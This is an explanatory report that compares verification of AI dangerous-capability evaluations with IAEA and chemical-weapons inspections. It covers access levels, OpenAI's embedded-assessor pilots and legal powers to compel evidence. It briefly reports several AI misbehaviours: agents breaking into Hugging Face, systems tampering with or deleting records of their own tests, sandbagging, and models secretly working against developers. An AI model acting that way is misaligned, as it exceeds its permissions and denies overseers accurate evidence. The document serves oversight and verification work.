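# Verifying dangerous-capability evaluations when the evaluated party supplies the key evidence

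## Why evidence supplied by the inspected party is a problem

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The company that built the system, the developer, usually runs these tests itself. Sometimes it also lets an outsider, the evaluator, run tests or review the results. Verification means checking whether the developer's claims about the system and the tests are true. Arms inspectors have long done comparable work on states. The International Atomic Energy Agency wrote its first inspection procedures in 1959, for a single research reactor in Japan (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

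In both fields, the inspected party has the most to lose from a bad finding and holds most of the evidence. A state under inspection controls the site, employs the people inspectors want to interview, keeps the logbooks and often operates the measuring instruments. A developer has the model and the computers that run it, and its staff decide which logs to keep and who may read them.

Such evidence can mislead without anybody lying, for example when staff write up the tests that worked and forget the ones they abandoned. Self-interest can also distort the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers compete on speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders can rarely tell from published material alone whether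 the company softened or withheld a bad result. This also hurts honest developers, who cannot prove they have nothing to hide with records that a dishonest developer could have written.

Verifiers can't refuse evidence just because the inspected party supplied it, since much of what they need (internal test results, training logs, a plant's production records) exists nowhere else. They have to work out how far they can rely on it.

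### The inspection bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the core of this work to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a facility's books with what the state has reported, then check that the material is there by counting, weighing, reading radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended monitoring systems.

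The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors watch states destroy their chemical weapons to confirm, in the OPCW's account, that the destruction is complete and that nobody diverts any of the stock. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants. Each year member states declare the sites that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations first hand, according to DESNZ, the British energy ministry and the UK's national authority for the convention. The OPCW also keeps inspectors ready for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, according to its *Inspectorate Division*. It aims to do all this while protecting national security and proprietary interests, which AI developers also ask of their evaluators.

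The UN Security Council created two further inspectorates, both for Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and supervise their destruction, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999 and had inspectors in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. Both commissions had unusually wide powers of access but still had to start from declarations that Iraq wrote.

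Biological weapons have no inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975, and the word "verification" does not appear in its text. Each member state judges the others' compliance with its own resources, as Filippa Lentzos explains in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. For example, in the 1990s Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect over its potato fields, and the member states held a formal consultative meeting in 1997. Both governments declared themselves satisfied with the process, which reached no verdict on whether the accusation was true. The convention's whole budget for 2023 was $2.1 million, according to IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute, and it paid for meetings and a support unit of four people. Governments are still negotiating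 over compliance and verification. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a risk model, which is a detailed path from a system's capability to real-world harm. The evaluator then designs tasks that represent steps on that path. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods that UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute (now called the AI Security Institute), used in its first year. For hacking, the institute made much use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the AI system must find a piece of text hidden inside a target computer. For other risks, it questioned the model, had specialists probe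 it by hand, or ran studies comparing people who had AI help with people who had only existing tools such as internet search.

Before the scored run, testers try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They try different prompts and settings, connect the model to software tools, train it further on similar tasks, and get around the safeguards that make it refuse. They keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones, because a model tuned on the scored tasks would look more capable than it is.

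The run leaves a transcript, a stored record of the model's inputs and outputs, the system's actions and, if it was kept, its written reasoning. Scoring turns the transcript into a number. A hacking challenge is easy to score because the system either found the flag or didn't. For open answers, human experts or a second language model mark against a written scheme. The evaluator compares the score with a baseline from people or other models, and ideally with a threshold fixed in advance that triggers some action. UK AISI described such agreed thresholds as a goal it was still working towards. The developer then decides whether to release the system, and with what safeguards.

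The evaluator needs something from the developer at every one of these steps.

| Step | What the evaluator gets from the developer | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | A list of model versions, and access to one of them | The version on test differs from the one that goes on sale |
| Setting the tasks | Knowledge of the training data and of planned uses | The model has already seen the answers, or the tasks miss how customers will use it |
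| Elicitation | Time, computing budget, a version without safeguards, the option of further training | A weak effort produces a reassuring score |
| Running the test | The computers that run the model, and its written reasoning | The evaluator sees the outputs and nothing of how the model reached them |
| Scoring | For tests the developer ran, its transcripts and its marks | The developer hands over a favourable selection |
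| Release decision | Notice of later changes, and leave to publish | The system changes after the test, or the findings stay private |

Developers vary widely in how much of this they grant. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, much like paying customers. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and evaluators relied on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

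The same researchers propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading outside audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. An audit at the lowest level takes from a few weeks to a few months, and the auditor still relies on formal written statements it has not checked about matters such as how the company trained the model. The researchers count a review by METR, a non-profit testing group, of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first examples of audits at this level. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, to a standard they call "treaty-grade". As of January 2026, they judged neither of the top two levels technically or organisationally feasible. UK AISI also made only modest claims for its own tests, and thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe.

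### Four questions for the verifier

A verifier with a pile of supplied evidence has four things to find out:

1. Is the record complete?
2. Is it genuine?
3. Did the testers examine the right object, and to its full ability?
4. What can the verifier learn without the inspected party?

A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. A developer might hand over every transcript it has, all of them authentic, from tests of a model it never meant to sell. Or the transcripts might be authentic and come from the right model, but omit the forty runs in which it succeeded. The fourth question matters because the other three are hard to settle from the record alone. Even a crude outside measurement gives the verifier something to check the record against.

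### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, which is the inspected party's formal account of what it has and has done. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant.

The completeness of the inspected party's declaration is much harder to check than its correctness. The declaration is correct if everything it lists exists and fits its description, and complete if it lists everything relevant that exists. An inspector can test correctness by picking items from the declaration and examining them. To test completeness, she would have to pick items from a list of everything that actually exists, which she doesn't have.

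Suppose a developer hands over records of 200 test runs, 10 of them falsified. An evaluator who rechecks 30 at random, and can recognise a false record when she rechecks it, has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose the developer falsified nothing but left out 10 other runs, the ones that went badly. The evaluator could recheck all 200 records and find every one true. She could learn of the missing runs only from something outside the records, or from a gap or mismatch within them.

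The IAEA's inspections had this problem before 1991. Its agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty always covered all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared. Carlson and colleagues, three safeguards specialists, explain why. Inspectors expected that a state diverting material from a declared plant would leave discrepancies in the accounts, and they designed their procedures to catch those. They knew that a state might instead build an entirely separate secret programme, but they believed that their methods could not detect one and that governments would never let them search freely for hidden sites. If such a programme existed, they assumed that another state's intelligence service would notice and tell them.

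In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a treaty member under regular inspection, had run just such a programme. The agency's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1993 the agency began an overhaul known as Programme 93+2. Some of the measures needed no new legal authority: unannounced inspections, swabs for traces of nuclear material at declared sites, and combined analysis of all the information about a state. Others required new authority, so in 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more and inspectors may go beyond the declared facilities. By May 2020 it was in force in 136 states.

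On this point, AI evaluation is roughly where the IAEA was before 1991. Evaluators examine the model the developer presents, but developers keep many others, as Brundage and colleagues note, including saved versions from different points in training (checkpoints), research models for internal use and special versions for particular customers. A finding that the flagship product lacks dangerous capabilities can be accurate and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

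### Where AI evaluation differs from weapons inspection

The most obvious difference between nuclear inspections and AI evaluations is their legal basis. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the IAEA access, and the agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council. An AI developer mostly lets evaluators in voluntarily, by contract. Its position may be closer to that of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, which choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw them at will. Few people would treat such an inspection as evidence about the rest of a country's nuclear work.

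Nuclear material is also a physical substance, so a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts. A trained model is a file that someone can copy without changing the original, so counting files will not reveal that a copy went elsewhere. Biology has a similar problem, since living agents occur in nature and reproduce, and UNIDIR's paper concludes that material accounting does not work for them. British diplomats, who doubted from the start that anyone could verify a biological treaty in the usual sense, have described the issue as one of "transparency, insight and candour". AI verifiers are slightly better off than biological ones, because the chips that train and run models are physical and can be counted.

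Weapons inspectors often want to know whether a state made the agent or enriched the uranium, while an AI evaluator wants to know what a system can do now. The evaluator's task is easier in one respect, since an evaluator with access can repeat a test, but inspectors can't repeat a past event. If a model fails a test, however, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. Findings also age quickly, because a new tool or a loosened filter changes what the system can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The difference between the two fields is not absolute, since IAEA inspectors also check present stocks, and a reviewer of AI tests must also establish whether the developer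 ran the tests it reports.

The last difference is that an AI system, unlike a drum of uranium, might tamper with the evidence about itself. A system that works through tools on a computer might change or delete the records of its own test, if its permissions allow. It might also spoil the evidence by performing below its true ability, which is called sandbagging and which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable. Either could happen without the developer's intent or knowledge, so even an honest company could pass on a record that its own system had falsified.

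## Agreeing on scope, access and publication before the work begins

Before an inspection starts, the verifier and the inspected party agree in a treaty or contract on what the verifier may examine, for how long, and what she may say about it afterwards. These terms determine much of what the inspection can establish. For example, an evaluator whose contract covers only one model can't report on the company's other models, however well she does the work.

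The terms need to cover the question, the period under review, the sites or systems, the data, the people on both sides, the time allowed, the payment and who controls the report. Any of these can go wrong if the inspected party decides it alone.

A developer that writes the evaluation question will tend to choose one it can answer well. "Does our product refuse to help with weapons?" is much narrower than "Could any system in this company help with weapons?", but readers may mistake a good answer to the first for an answer to the second. The developer can also give the evaluator its best-behaved model, or provide summaries instead of transcripts.

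The period matters because dangerous behaviour may appear long before a product goes on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in selling longer engagements, but the point about timing holds anyway.

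The parties also need to agree on which staff will take part from each side. A state may reject individual IAEA inspectors under its safeguards agreement, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the most experienced. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group working there. An inspected party can do similar damage by choosing which of its own employees the verifier meets.

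Evaluators of AI systems often get very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few days, an evaluator will mostly run tests she already has. She can't design new ones for that model or repeat those that broke.

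OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or free computing, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Payment by the inspected party doesn't necessarily make an inspection unreliable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states normally pay for the inspectors who watch them destroy their chemical weapons, but they can't hire a different inspectorate.

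A developer that controls what evaluators publish can undo the benefits of good terms on scope and access. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside evaluators to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts also classed the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what restrictions she had worked under. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators did publish reports under such terms.

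### Inspection rights in the nuclear agreements

The IAEA works from existing agreements instead of negotiating these terms before every visit. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons provides for three types of inspection, and the Additional Protocol adds another kind of visit, called complementary access.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
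| Ad hoc inspection | To check a state's first inventory and later changes to it, or material that is about to cross a border | Places where the inventory or earlier inspections point to nuclear material | One week; 24 hours for border transfers |
| Routine inspection | To compare reports, records and material | Agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities | One week; 24 hours for many plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium; some visits come unannounced |
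| Special inspection | To obtain what the agency needs when ordinary inspections and the state's explanations fall short | Further places, by agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access | To look for undeclared material or work, or resolve an inconsistency | Anywhere on a declared nuclear site, and certain places beyond it | 24 hours; two hours or less if inspectors are already visiting the site |

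Routine IAEA inspectors see only the agreed points, which is partly why they visited Iraq regularly before 1991 and missed a secret programme. Special inspections were supposed to cover such cases, but they begin with a consultation, and a government with something to hide can refuse at that stage. The agency's board may then declare the access essential and urgent. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board made a formal finding against North Korea over the refusal and reported it to the Security Council, but the inspectors never got their samples.

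Complementary access is less dramatic and much more useful day to day. The agency must give its reasons in writing and must normally let the state explain an inconsistency first. It may not mechanically check a state's whole declaration site by site. But the state has agreed in advance that inspectors can visit a building that holds no declared nuclear material and ask what goes on there.

These notice periods suit physical evidence. In 24 hours a state can lock a door or move a drum, but it will struggle to remove every trace of uranium from a workshop. Anyone with the right permissions, however, can delete a computer log in seconds. An AI evaluator would therefore gain more from requiring the evaluated party to preserve records well before she asks for them than from arriving at short notice.

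### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear agreements in one respect. Any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention and its Verification Annex set out the procedure:

1. The accusing state sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 states. It has to name the site and explain the suspected breach.
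2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. If it does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
3. The Director-General gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry.
4. The accused state may propose a different perimeter, as long as it encloses the one requested. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Talks about the perimeter may last another 72 hours, and if they fail, the accused state's version stands. Meanwhile the state must record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors may check them.
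5. The team must get inside no later than 108 hours after arriving in the country. It then has up to 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to more.
6. The accused state sees a draft report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and may ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of circulation. The OPCW's staff decide which changes to accept. The final report follows within 30 days, and the council considers whether a breach took place.

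Up to five days can therefore pass after the warning before inspectors enter the site. The negotiators accepted this delay because the right to inspect covers military bases and private factories that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and whose owners have legitimate secrets.

To protect those secrets, the convention provides for managed access. The inspected state may clear papers from desks, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present. If there are many similar buildings, it may restrict inspectors to a few that they choose at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one or two inspectors to a room. But a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the question some other way, for example by helping inspectors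 establish that a cabinet it won't open holds no nerve agent.

Some of these methods would carry over to AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of what each evaluator opened. Brundage and colleagues add AI-written summaries of documents that are too sensitive to share. The comparison fails when an evaluator's question is vaguer than a chemical inspector's. An instrument can show only that a listed chemical is present in a sample, and that fully answers the inspector's question. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives its developers can't say beforehand which line of a training log will matter, so redacting part of the log may hide the answer.

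No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Even in Syria, where the OPCW found repeated use of chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013, the organisation used specially created missions instead. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to risk its reputation on one location and may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. A clean result would help the accused state even if it had moved the weapons the week before. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to obstruct it.

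### Four ways of examining an AI developer

Outsiders currently examine AI developers in roughly four ways, and each one supports a different conclusion.

In a methodology review, the evaluator assesses the developer's tests without running them again. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. The company had trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the computing power to repeat this, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed parts of the process in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. A reviewer can judge from this whether the method was sound as described, but has to trust that the company followed it and reported the results accurately.

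Independent testing gives first-hand evidence about a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints. Some tested versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning. Such a team can report what the model did in its tests, but those results don't cover what it does inside the company, where it may have different tools and permissions.

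An evaluator who reviews raw records reads transcripts of what systems did in training or in use. She can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, provided the developer has kept the transcripts and hands them over. The volume of transcripts is a serious difficulty. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who had six days on site, delegated much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

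An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months and can combine all of these. If a transcript looks odd, she can ask an engineer about it, then request the checkpoint and run a test. This makes embedded assessment the most promising of the four for finding unknown problems. But the assessor also depends on the developer for her desk, laptop and each new permission, so the terms matter even more than in a week of remote testing.

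### Grading access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of a single model. At the first, AL1, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, with minimal information about how the company built the model. They think this may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. One good demonstration is enough for an evaluator at AL1 to show that a dangerous ability exists, but this level of access makes it hard to show that the ability is absent.

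If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 37% chance of never seeing one. If she makes 300 attempts and sees no dangerous answers, she can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and only for the prompts and settings she used. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts could still succeed several times at a rate within that limit.

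AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information about the model. For example, the evaluator may see the probability the model gave each possible next word, so she can notice that a dangerous answer was fairly likely even if it never appeared in her sample. Results from the developer's own tests also help her find gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for releases with a significant jump in ability.

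At AL3 the evaluator has comprehensive information and full access to the model's internal calculations, and can train the model further. If the model refuses a task or seems to be performing below its ability, she can try to remove that behaviour through training and then test what the model can do. This access supports the strongest claims about what a model can't do. It also gives her material that would be very damaging if malicious people obtained it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that such access needs stronger safeguards.

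They match the three levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. This is their own interpretation, so a company that signs the code could read it differently.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels instead grade how little an audit takes on trust:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.
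- AAL-2 gives the auditor more private information and less need to rely on the company's statements. She can begin to judge risks across the company, including those from systems it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 would extend the audit across the relevant systems and processes, with still fewer assumptions.
- AAL-4 would also rule out serious deception.

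A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and know nothing about the company's other models. Conversely, an auditor might examine a company's governance and computing records in depth without seeing any model's internals. Readers of a report therefore need both ratings.

### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was matching a similar pledge by Anthropic, which has an arrangement with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

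Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further details of Apollo's access.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code and datasets, records of training runs, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints |
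| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

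The four focus mainly on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards, rather than dangerous capabilities. Their terms are still the best available guide to what a developer will currently accept from an outsider working inside the company.

**Time and scope.** Apollo Research has six people and four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December, including Christmas, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions plans for a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. Choosing the largest run at least leaves less room for picking a flattering one. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not settled its scope at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

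METR had asked for considerably more. Its alignment assessment proposal of October 2026 described a broad survey of misbehaviour, focused on the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR thought assessors should ideally be able to use the developer's code and computer systems much as the developer's own researchers do, including the code that trains the models and the simulators. It also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

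Transluce can request access to more data as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to check that promise, since almost any internal record of a frontier model involves intellectual property. Unlike a state under managed access, OpenAI doesn't appear to have accepted a general duty to answer an evaluator's question by other means when it withholds material.

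OpenAI reviews and approves Transluce's staff before they start, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but may interview only those OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't tell them about a buried test result without OpenAI's knowledge. Representatives of the inspected state also sit in on chemical inspectors' interviews, but the inspectors may ask to interview any member of a facility's staff and can record a refusal.

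Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal written assurance or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to give the assurance, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ran a test five times and kept the best result. Apollo can't publish that on her word alone. If it finds the other four runs in the logs, it can publish the finding on that evidence. If the logs are missing or out of scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. The rule has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour. The drawback is that when a fact exists only in people's memories and the company refuses to confirm it, the public may learn only that the company refused.

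Apollo plans two public reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's requests for redactions. It will give the full version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee. Both organisations can describe the conditions they worked under, which is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts.

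OpenAI is giving Transluce access to at least one model that exists only inside the company, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about such models. If Transluce's public report contains nothing alarming about them, readers will not be able to tell whether Transluce found nothing alarming or found something it could report only to the committee.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a verifier shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims without knowing more about what Goodfire can publish against OpenAI's wishes.

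### The dispute over "employee-like access"

The terms disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. She said colleagues help investigators find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and set different terms for each assessor. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

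Mowshowitz raises a more fundamental problem than the missing Slack accounts, which is that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. This would probably keep the pilots short of AAL-2 as a whole on Brundage and colleagues' scale, even though the assessors see much more private information than most earlier evaluators did. The assessors can support findings about particular training runs and tests, but they would need a wider remit to judge the company.

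OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI listing source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources on offer. Few evaluators had seen any of these before. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the pilots are a real advance, but its case that they fulfil the September pledge is weak.

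By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). The November announcement had listed four claims for Apollo to assess, covering training, testing, internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal what it was doing. But it divided the work into two stages and described the access only for the first, which may explain the disagreement. An agreement that names the models, dates and records for every question would leave less open to interpretation. It should also specify who decides when the parties disagree, preferably someone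 other than the developer.

### Legal powers to compel evidence

All of these assessments depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI says they support its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that accord is also voluntary.

The European Commission has powers that don't depend on consent. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The closest thing AI has to a challenge inspection is an evaluation of this kind prompted by an alert from the Act's scientific panel. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through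 an API or other technical means.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act therefore penalizes omissions, which most voluntary agreements don't. However, the duties apply only to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses purely for its own internal work may fall outside them.

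California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety framework and, when they release a new model, state how far they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. A verifier can hold a company to these documents, but the act gives them no right to enter the company to check them.

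US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and the model on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

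Courts can also compel a company to hand over evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, as ITPro reports. In an American civil suit, each side can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that destroys or withholds records. The state's lawyers could therefore read the Slack messages that OpenAI's four assessors can't. However, a judge may seal the messages, and the case could settle before anyone else sees them.

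## Balancing declared records against measured quantities

The IAEA audits a plant's books against its actual stock, a process it calls nuclear material accountancy. An operator who takes plutonium can rewrite the books, but the tanks will still hold less plutonium than before.

The accounts cover a defined part of a plant, called a material balance area, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The work goes roughly like this:

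1. The operator records every movement of material and keeps the papers behind each entry, such as weighing slips and shipping documents. He also keeps operating records of how the plant ran.
2. Usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand. The state reports the stock, the movements since the last count and the resulting balance to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, and the accounts with the operating records. A reactor's power output, for example, determines roughly how much plutonium its fuel should contain.
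4. Inspectors choose some containers at random and measure the contents themselves.
5. The agency works out the balance and decides whether any difference is too large to blame on measurement error.

The methods in step 4 vary a lot in precision. Counting finds only missing containers. Radiation detectors measure the contents to within 1–10%, and laboratory analysis to within 0.1–1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. If an operator skimmed 2% from every container, laboratory analysis might well be the only method that detected it.

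The difference between the books and the measured stock is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant produced, and shipments include measured waste and losses to radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. Its MUF is 10 kg.

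In a store of individually numbered fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the IAEA's glossary treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, MUF would be exactly zero only by coincidence, because staff have to calculate the plutonium in a tank from the volume and concentration of the liquid. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment, and some goes into waste that is very hard to measure. In some years the plant will appear to have gained plutonium. Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, but not the error from a scale that always reads slightly high.

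### The smallest loss accountancy can detect

The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% on the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard error (σ) is therefore 80 kg.

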